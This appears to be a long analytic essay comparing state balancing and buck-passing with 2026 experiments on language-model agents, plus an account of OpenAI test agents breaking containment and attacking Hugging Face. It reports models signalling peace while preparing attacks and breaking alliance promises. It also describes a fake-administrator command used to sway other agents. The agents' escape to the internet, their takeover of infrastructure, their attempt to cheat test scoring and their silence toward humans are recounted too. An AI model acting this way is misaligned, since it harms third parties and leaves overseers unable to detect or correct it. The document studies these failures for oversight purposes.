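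The test also leaves out much of what makes governments respond late. A model that recommends balancing does not have to raise taxes or face voters, and it cannot recommend waiting a year for better evidence. Its advice counts as balancing even if the state increases its strength only marginally, which Schweller might well call underbalancing. In the scenarios about intervention abroad, all the models chose the strongest response less often when they could choose a milder one. If they had been given an option to wait, they might similarly have chosen balancing less often.

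Jensen and colleagues kept the full set of questions private because they planned to repeat the test on newer models. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 resolutions of the United Nations General Assembly. All four voted less like the United States than like any other permanent member of the Security Council. These votes measure political preferences, but a vote for arms control does not show whether a model would take on the burden of resisting an aggressor or leave it to a neighbour.

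### Attacking before anyone has grown

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models act as the players in 320 games. In each period, every agent either attacked or did nothing, and any attack ended the game. Chupilkin told the agents that the best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and that the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents knew this in only one version. Another version had three agents instead of two, and a third let two agents send each other messages.

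The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. Each model played 20 games of each version. The figures for individual models are calculated from the differences and averages that Chupilkin reports.

| Model | Two agents | Three agents | Two agents, known end | Two agents, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
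| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Wars usually began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act. In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars did. This is the opposite of the delay seen in threatened states. GPT-5's explanation for one attack was that it "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Chupilkin cautions that the model was instructed to produce such explanations, and that they may not reveal how it reached its choice.

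The instructions may have encouraged early attacks. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes but did not specify whether rewards added up over several peaceful periods. If the ranking applies only once, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. If every peaceful period brings a new reward, not attacking can bring a higher total. Claude Sonnet's output described peace as a continuing stream of rewards, so part of the difference between models may come from different interpretations of the rules.

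Allowing messages reduced the number of wars, but 33 of the 34 that remained also began in the first period. According to Chupilkin, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so the fall in first-period wars from 51 to 33 cannot be due to what the other agent wrote. Perhaps the prospect of talking was enough to make peace look achievable.

The game does not test balancing, because no agent grows stronger. An agent that waits risks a surprise attack, but its rival will not become harder to stop. Even with three agents, none can form an alliance or choose whom to attack. Buck-passing would also make no sense, because an agent that does nothing while another attacks gets the worst outcome.

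The effect of a game's time horizon depends heavily on whether power shifts. In Tingley's experiment on people, where bargaining strength shifted, a longer expected future led to more waste. In Chupilkin's game, where power did not shift, agents fought less when they did not know how long the game would last, because peace might continue to benefit them. Chupilkin lists shifting power and alliance commitments among the features that later experiments could add.

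### Deadlines and stated intentions

In one set of simulated nuclear crises, a model held back for too long. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 games. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat, which fits GPT-5.2's record. However, GPT-5.2 played only twelve games against the other models, and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

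None of the models accommodated its opponent or withdrew, although their options went as far as surrender. At most, they reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. In Powell's analysis a concession is sometimes the better choice, so refusing to concede does not necessarily make the models good at resisting aggression. The games also began with the two sides already in a crisis, so the models did not have to notice a growing danger and could not leave it to a third state.

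Each turn, Payne had the models announce an intention and separately choose an action. They sometimes signalled peace while preparing to attack. A neighbour that judged such a model by its statements would recognise the threat late, much as Chamberlain did when he trusted Hitler's word.

Language models can be much gentler in other settings. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game in which they played the United States and Denmark in a dispute over Greenland. A simple model of coercion predicted that the United States would apply pressure and Denmark would give in. The language models instead cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the basic version. Because the United States often held back, the result is weak evidence about whether Denmark would have resisted a determined attempt to take the island.

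A model's stated reasons may sound milder than its actions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with student teams in four crisis simulations. Three of the simulations had two rounds: one on the Middle East, one on the United States, China and Taiwan, and one on the Arctic. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent. All six models chose harsher actions in the second round, while their explanations mostly stressed stability, cooperation and avoiding risk.

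The students' choices also became harsher, so the scenarios may account for some of the change. A harsher action can be a sensible way to restore stability, so the contrast with the stated reasons does not prove deception. But someone who read only the stated reasons would probably have underestimated how far the models were escalating.

### Whether players unite against a leader

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to a test of balancing. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) describes the rules. Seven players run European powers, negotiate in private and then move at the same time. A player who captures 18 of the 34 supply centres wins outright, and otherwise the survivors may share a draw. The others therefore all benefit from stopping a player who has reached 14, though each would prefer that someone else do the fighting.

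In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy. In their main test, the model under study played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. After each round of talks, the players rated one another on a scale from enemy to ally. As models gained supply centres, they increasingly rated everyone else as an enemy, while the other players' ratings of them stayed closer to neutral.

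The weaker players may still have noticed the danger. A player can attack the leader despite a neutral rating, and Duffy and colleagues did not measure how often or how soon the others joined forces. The instructions may also have affected how the players responded. They made control of 18 centres the only acceptable result and did not mention stopping someone else from winning. A player following them has little reason to use its armies to secure a shared draw.

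OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew. Good relations could help a rising power avoid resistance, as in Edelstein's account of patient rising powers, but they may also have held o3 back. It clearly outscored Kimi-K2, the next-best model in the main test, when players could not negotiate, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that players are reluctant to take territory from their friends.

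In one game, Kimi-K2, playing Turkey, appeased o3's Russia by giving up Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia kept advancing and eliminated Turkey two game years later. In another game, Kimi-K2 invaded Italy after Italy had met its demands. Duffy and colleagues chose these two games as illustrations, so the games show that such behaviour can occur but not how common it is.

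A separate experiment tested whether a threatened player could weaken a coalition by talking. Every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiations to change their minds. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved little. Lies succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a fake administrator's command succeeded 31 per cent of the time. Success meant only that another player no longer rated Turkey as an enemy. Turkey was also a weak survivor, not a rising power, and the same small model, Mistral-Small, played Turkey and all six opponents. Still, an expansionist that could use such tricks might divide its opponents as easily as Qin did with rumours.

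Agreeing to resist together is easier than doing it. Duffy and colleagues used eight games per model to check whether four models kept their promises in the next set of moves. The models broke between 66 and 76 per cent of their promises to support another player, and between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack. They kept promises to stay neutral far more often. A coalition against a leader depends mainly on promises of support and joint attack. A model that recommends an alliance on the CFPD benchmark does not have to act on that recommendation.

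Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes, since a player can mean to support an ally but write the wrong move. In the main test, the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4o, to decide which promises counted as broken, and repeated judgements agreed only moderately well.

Duffy and colleagues also made Mistral-Small less passive simply by rewriting its instructions to demand aggressive moves. The share of its orders that left units in place fell from 58.9 to 24.1 per cent. Inaction in these games may therefore depend heavily on the designer's instructions, so it is weak evidence that a model would respond late if someone else gave it a different goal.

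## Language-model agents sharing a cost or a duty

In the simulations of rival states, language models seldom had to give something up for a benefit that other players would share. Researchers have tested this separately by asking models to contribute to a shared fund or to work in teams where no single agent is responsible for the result. These experiments show whether AI agents leave contributions and duties to one another, as buck-passing states do. None of the agents faced an adversary that was growing stronger, so the results are only indirect evidence about late responses to a rising power.

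### Paying the same at every level of risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play 3,950 collective-risk games under Milinski and colleagues' rules, in which six players with 40 units each must raise 120 over ten rounds or risk losing what they have kept. If p is the probability of that loss, a player who gives x units in total can expect to end with

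40 − x if the fund reaches 120, and (1 − p) × (40 − x) if it does not.

Giving an equal share of 20 units each is better for the group than giving nothing if

20 > (1 − p) × 40, and therefore p > 1/2.

A group keeps the most on average by contributing nothing when the risk is below 50 per cent and exactly 120 units when it is above. But even when the risk is high, a player who expects the others to contribute nothing has no reason to contribute, because one player cannot fill the fund alone.

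In 550 of the games, six copies of one model played together at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certainty. The table shows the average number of units each player gave. For the third column of figures, the models were told in the prompt that only their own final payoff mattered.

| Model | Zero risk | Risk of 10 or 90 per cent | Zero risk, told only own payoff matters | Groups that reached the target, all risks |
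|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 100% |

Every model except Grok gave about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Grok gave so much that its players could expect to keep only 5 of their 40 units. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also paid at zero risk, where paying lowered the player's payoff and helped nobody. A very cautious player might reasonably give up half its money to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, but caution cannot explain paying when there is no risk.

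The original prompt hinted at an equal split and said that the group "must" reach the target. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's payments, and most models still paid at zero risk when the wording was neutral. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered had a much larger effect. Even then, Claude and Gemini gave about 20 units at a 10 per cent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's payments clearly rose with the risk, from 7.7 units at 10 per cent to 20.1 at 90 per cent.

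Huynh and colleagues also asked the models, outside the game, whether paying or keeping the money had the higher average payoff. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk rose, but in the game they gave nearly the same amount regardless of the risk. So a model that recommends the right course on a test such as the CFPD benchmark may not follow it when it has to act.

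Steady payment is not a response to danger, even though it looks like the opposite of free-riding. Suppose Brill spends 2 per cent of its income on arms every year, whatever Aster does. Brill looks prudent while Aster is quiet, but when Aster doubles its army, Brill still spends 2 per cent. Its earlier spending was therefore no sign that it was watching Aster. This weakness doesn't show up in the game because the target never changes, and 2 units a round from everyone always meets it exactly. Gemini worked out the equal split from the target even without the hints, so it might well give more if the researchers announced a higher target.

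### How one missing payment sinks a group

In another 1,000 games, a single model played with five scripted partners. Each partner either gave a fixed amount (0, 2 or 4 units) or copied the group's average. The model should keep its money if all its partners give nothing, because the target is out of reach, or if they all give 4, because they reach it without the model. The models played perfectly in only 186 games, and in all of those the best choice was the equal share they usually gave.

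The models did not know that their partners followed a script, so it could make sense to give at first to see how the others behaved, but there was no reason to give once the outcome was settled. With partners who gave nothing, Qwen still gave 12.1 units on average after the target had become impossible to reach, and Grok gave 11.1, while the other three models almost stopped giving. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, because the prompt did not show the running total.

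Most of the models did give less when their partners were generous. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units when the other five players were copies of Grok, and Claude and Gemini stopped contributing once the fund was full. This is the closest the experiment comes to buck-passing, and it resembles Little Atlantis relying on its larger ally. It did no harm because Grok's contributions were more than enough to keep the group safe.

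Qwen's behaviour did far more damage. It usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If five players give 20 units each and Qwen gives 18, the fund ends at 118, 2 units short of the target, and everyone's savings are at risk. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, while all-Gemini groups never failed. Groups of Claude or Grok gave more than they needed to, so they could absorb the same shortfall.

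Qwen skipped the last payment about as often when the group needed it as when it did not, so this was probably not a deliberate attempt to let others pay. The rate also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. But a coalition that aims for exactly enough strength can fail as easily when a member drops out for such reasons as when one deliberately free-rides. Huynh and colleagues ran only ten games in most conditions, all in English, and tested versions of Qwen and Grok that do not reason at length before answering.

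### When users copy whatever pays

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies in advance and turn them into computer programs. They instructed a model to look after either itself or the group. The 9,216 programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 to 256, with only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round as input.

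In each round of the collective-risk game, each player could keep 1 unit or give it up. If at least half the players gave, everyone received 2. In a test that covered every possible history of a short game, programs written for the group's benefit gave between 70 and 91 per cent of the time and selfish ones between 19 and 24 per cent, so the models had largely followed their instructions. Groups with a large majority of selfish programs did worse, especially large groups.

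Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom could copy the model and instruction of a user who was earning more. They ran it only with groups of 4 and 64. In the table, a welfare score of 0 is the worst possible result for the group and 100 is the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with the collective instruction, groups of 4 | Users with the collective instruction, groups of 64 |
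|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65 | 4 | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57 | 23 | 18% | 9% |
| Using a shared resource | 91 | 15 | 56% | 19% |

The payoffs in the public goods game help explain the drift towards selfishness. The game doubles each unit a player gives and divides the result equally among the group, so the giver gets back 0.5 units in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn so much that other users copy them.

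The selfishness in this simulation came from users' instructions and spread because users cared only about earnings. Unlike states, the agents could not negotiate or build a reputation. The simulation is therefore a warning about competition among many anonymous agents, and does not show that models become selfish by themselves.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, with partly opposite results. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, because a model that gives less than its partners earns more than they do. At a 90 per cent risk, groups then reached the target 47 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. But when thirty agents mixed in groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini's equal share at risks of 50 and 90 per cent. The two studies are compatible, because Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that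 shared a cost, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six.

### Whether reasoning leads to free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that language models that produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer often become free-riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and each started every round with 20 tokens. The game multiplied the common pool by 1.6 and shared it equally. If all seven were in the same pool, a player got back only about 0.23 of each token it gave, so each did best by giving nothing, even though all did better if everyone gave.

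OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions and o1-preview did so in 51 per cent, while the four conventional models never did. The results for o3-mini fit the conclusion less well. It gave 5 tokens or fewer in 7 per cent of its decisions at the low reasoning setting, none at medium and 30 per cent at high. Yet its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each for o1-preview and the high setting of o3-mini, so those figures are especially uncertain.

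Players could also join a group whose members spent tokens to reward or punish one another. All the language models, including those that cooperated best, preferred rewarding to punishing, whereas people in an earlier experiment with the same design punished more often than they rewarded. Punishing a free-rider uses up tokens, so each member would rather leave it to somebody else, and it is unclear how these models would hold a group together if one member kept refusing to contribute.

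Later work suggests a narrower conclusion. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested reasoning models from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 families and found that they responded mainly to their partner's strategy. When the game made cooperation the better choice, they cooperated every time, unlike the non-reasoning models, though each model had only one run in each condition of that game. If the pattern holds, reasoning may make models follow incentives more closely, so that they free-ride or cooperate depending on which benefits them more.

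Other results make it hard to generalise. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used 38 games and found that cooperation differed between providers and between generations of models. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), cooperation in a ten-round public goods game started at roughly 40 to 60 per cent and then declined. It fell faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese than in English.

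How well agents cooperate also depends on what they know about one another. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small model play a public goods game for 20 rounds. The group did best when agents saw only an anonymous summary of the previous round. When they could see what particular players had done, they tended to copy those players, and free-riding spread. Governments often publish military spending to shame allies who pay too little, but these agents had no way to reward or punish one another for what they saw.

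### One agent against a team of nine

Agents can also neglect a duty when they would lose nothing by performing it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer. The programmers worked on shared files but could not message one another.

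The main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. A program that met the 95 per cent target would have to catch 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to decide how much of each to give up.

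Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety as the percentage of sepsis cases caught. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts of each run. It recorded whether any agent had tried the finished program on real patient data and whether any had seen the program miss many sepsis cases. It also recorded whether agents that saw this harm tried to fix it, said that another agent should fix it, argued that it did not need fixing, or did nothing. Mythos Preview's teams tested the program less often than the single agent did, even though any of a team's nine agents could have run the test. The teams also noticed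 harm less often and were less likely to fix the harm they noticed.

Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to about 4 once the analysis adjusted for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. This is consistent with diffusion of responsibility but does not prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours and did not control them.

In a second task, the agents built a program that recommended 50 news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting readers. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. The sepsis results therefore do not show that teams generally become less safe as models improve. Testing, noticing and fixing explained only about 16 per cent of the average gap in the news task, and even that could have been due to chance.

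These teams also differed from a crowd of bystanders because each programmer had a narrow assignment. The single agent was responsible for the whole program. A programmer that kept to its own part was following instructions, and one that rewrote everyone else's work could have caused other problems. The neglect may therefore have come as much from how the manager divided the work as from the presence of other agents. Giving all nine agents the whole task would help separate these explanations.

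### Naming who is responsible

Srinivasan and colleagues then had the manager name one of the eight programmers as safety lead. This agent had to make sure the whole program met the safety goal, and could change any file to do so. In some teams, the manager also wrote down the safety goals for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows how many more points each arrangement scored than the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

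| Model | Single agent | Team with a safety lead | Team with a lead and written goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 38 | 36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 16 | 19 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | −1 | 11 |

Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap. Neither did having programmers report concerns to the manager or having agents review one another's work for safety. Teams with a lead were much more like a single agent in how they tested the program and repaired harm. In the volunteer's dilemma, too, a group does best when everyone knows which member will act. But these agents gave up nothing by volunteering, so the lead probably helped simply because its job now included checking the whole program and it had the authority to fix what it found.

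On their own, the written goals raised the average score by about 15 points without making teams test more or notice more harm. The goals seem instead to have made each programmer more cautious about its own part.

On the news task, a safety lead alone added 1.5 points on average, while a lead and written goals together added 8.5. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. An independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of Opus 4.1's teams above those of a single agent, though another language model did the scoring. The remedy is promising but has not worked equally well in every test. Anthropic made all the models and employs two of the paper's authors.

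### Deferring to reviewers who do not exist

A model may also fail to act on what it knows because it believes that others have already settled the matter. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, ran 22,500 trials in which a model had to find a code by linking three facts in a computer log. They also suggested a wrong code in the prompt. In most trials they told the model, falsely, that one, two, three or five AI auditors would check its answer. If they mentioned at least two, they added that the auditors had unanimously agreed on the wrong code.

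With background text from software projects, GPT-5.4 found the right code in every trial with no auditors, in 97 per cent of trials with one auditor, and in 23 per cent with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy never fell below 59 per cent with any kind of background text, and the auditors had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect, but conclude that the reported agreement lowered accuracy, rather than the mere presence of others. A single auditor who had endorsed nothing made little difference in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98 to 25 per cent, which might be a real case of leaving the work to someone else.

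The design cannot settle this, because no model was told about several auditors who had not yet agreed. Accuracy also mostly improved when the number of auditors rose from two to five, though the mix of auditors changed too. A model that accepts a false consensus is conforming, which is different from expecting someone else to do the work.

GPT-5.4 often found the evidence for the right answer but still gave the wrong one. In the software trials with two auditors, its written reasoning scored 68 per cent for citing the facts that led to the right code, about three times its accuracy. A team that relies on its members to report a danger could therefore miss one that a member had already recognised.

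## How people and institutions answered overreaching AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software, and had meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

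Two reports published on 26 August make it possible to measure the response lag. OpenAI wrote one, a technical account of the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report examines the agents' messages and written reasoning.

### From the first sign to containment

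| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store | – |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software store until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
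| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and went public on 16 July |
| 19 July | Spread through OpenAI's own research systems | A new alert started an investigation |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI found the link, stopped the tests, and told Hugging Face and then the public |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

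OpenAI began containing the agents about eight weeks after the internal team's observation in late May and 23 days after the alert of 27 June. The agents took only three days to get from their new message board to Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's staff had trouble noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying it out. One team saw the messages in May and responders identified the message board in June, but in early July the leaders of incident response still did not understand how significant it was. The on-call staff knew about the board on 27 June and let the test continue. The repairs of 5 and 6 July were a real countermeasure, but agents were back on the internet about two days later. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

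Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The 27 June decision is fairly easy to understand, because a test of hacking ability produces suspicious activity even when it goes as planned. The 7 July restart is harder to defend, because responders already knew that agents had taken over part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

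OpenAI would have lost time and results by stopping the test, while much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face. A company in this position has less reason to be careful than one that would suffer all the damage itself, though neither report shows that the staff reasoned this way.

Part of the attack also ended by luck. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect an outside process killed them but do not know which one. Hugging Face therefore faced far fewer agents when it shut them out the next day.

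OpenAI now expects its on-call teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the alert of 27 June also reached people who could have acted on it, so the new rule on pausing may matter more than the better monitoring.

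### Slower disclosures elsewhere

Three other incidents took longer to become public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Google confirmed a breach of its own in September. The third incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Time between |
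|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | 7 to 10 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's test breach | May | September | 3 to 5 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | The government learned on 10 September | 10 to 14 weeks |

OpenAI's disclosure was quick compared with the others, but it came after the victim had gone public. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion, but it did not yet know whose system it was. When disclosure takes several months, the developer may have failed to notice what its agents did, or may have noticed and kept quiet while it investigated. Either way, the organisations affected had no chance to protect themselves in the meantime.

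### The agents that did not join

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 500 of them did not join the attack on Hugging Face, but few of these seem to have objected. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began and found that over 90 per cent joined, which leaves at most about 50 that did not. The rest of the 500 had probably stopped running before the attack or found the board later, so most of them may never have faced a clear choice.

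Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused outright to take part after reasoning that the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen access but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third probably took part in the attack but blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to data, which it considered social engineering. More often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on, with one giving the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it".

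None of the agents reported the attack to a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting someone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to do it, though they did not look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, which only other agents read.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and some agents ruined their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group, so this was not ordinary free-riding. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, which may partly explain their behavior. An agent with an explicit duty to report might have behaved differently, as the safety leads did in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams.

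About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 1,200 agents should not be counted as independent witnesses. If a model tends to stay silent, adding more copies of it does little to make a report more likely. A coalition of states, by contrast, at least contains governments with different interests and information.

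The finding about silence also has a weakness, because Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and could not rule out that it had missed or misrepresented something. But if an agent had alerted someone at OpenAI, that person could presumably have said so.

### Overreach without a bid for power

The agents exceeded their bounds, but neither report shows that they were accumulating power as an expansionist would. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scoring system. Sixty-six also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, which suggests that agents with a narrow goal may still acquire access because it is useful.

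Some of that access outlasted the agents that obtained it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software store. These agents were still working on tests, however, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. The incident is therefore better evidence about how people respond to overreach than about what an expansionist agent would do.

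### Pausing alone or only with others

One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. Developers that took the warning seriously had to decide how much to give up while their competitors carried on.

According to Semafor, Anthropic's revised safety policy, in force from 24 February, dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

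The argument for this condition is a serious one. If a careful company pauses while it is level with a careless one, the careless one may overtake it, and the pause will have set the careful company back without making anyone safer. Unlike a state that passes the buck, a company that sets this condition need not expect anyone else to act in its place. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would ever pause, and in a close race none would.

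The table sets this policy beside later steps by companies and the US government.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Did it depend on others? |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic revises its pause policy | Yes, on its lead over competitors |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and delays its largest planned training run until 28 August | No |
| August | Anthropic reports that it has halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments | No |
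| 12 September | Anthropic commits to embedded outside evaluators | No |
| September | OpenAI pledges to match that commitment | It followed Anthropic's |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate | Yes |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses work in which its most capable models use tools, and shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
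| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | A joint step, but voluntary |

OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals. It paused in late September after an agent, by OpenAI's account, got around internet restrictions during training. However, OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since its agents had already attacked its systems and another breach could damage its business. Portugal paid for forces it needed in Angola, and a company may likewise take precautions that serve its own purposes. The pauses are weak evidence of whether it would take precautions that mostly benefit others.

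Slower industry-wide progress is closer to a collective good, and the proposals for it remained conditional. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for coordination that no company could deliver alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with its general aim. The commitment on evaluators is more encouraging, because Anthropic moved first and OpenAI soon promised to follow. But promises are easy to make at this stage, and many of the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment gave less than they had pledged.

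Companies and the US government also left difficult steps to each other. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which would spare any one company from bearing the burden of caution alone. A company may also want such rules because it expects competitors to find them harder to meet. President Trump rejected new guardrails within days. Under the accord that he and the companies signed later that month, firms police themselves, with an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

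On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, and five days later an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Neither measure by itself limits how fast a company may develop its models.

The METR investigation shows difficulties that outside auditors may face. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed the list of questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of computing credits for their analysis. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI gave them much more data when they asked. An auditor that a company could not turn away would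 have less reason to worry. According to The Decoder, METR has also called for fuller investigations, which might take weeks or months, into the causes of such incidents.

### The case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. On this view, each company can fix its own problems without stopping everyone else. OpenAI's experiments give this some support. When it ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from its public products, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The danger may therefore have come largely from unusual test conditions. But the experiments were preliminary and run by the company responsible, and developers still need to test models without their usual safeguards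 to learn what they can do.

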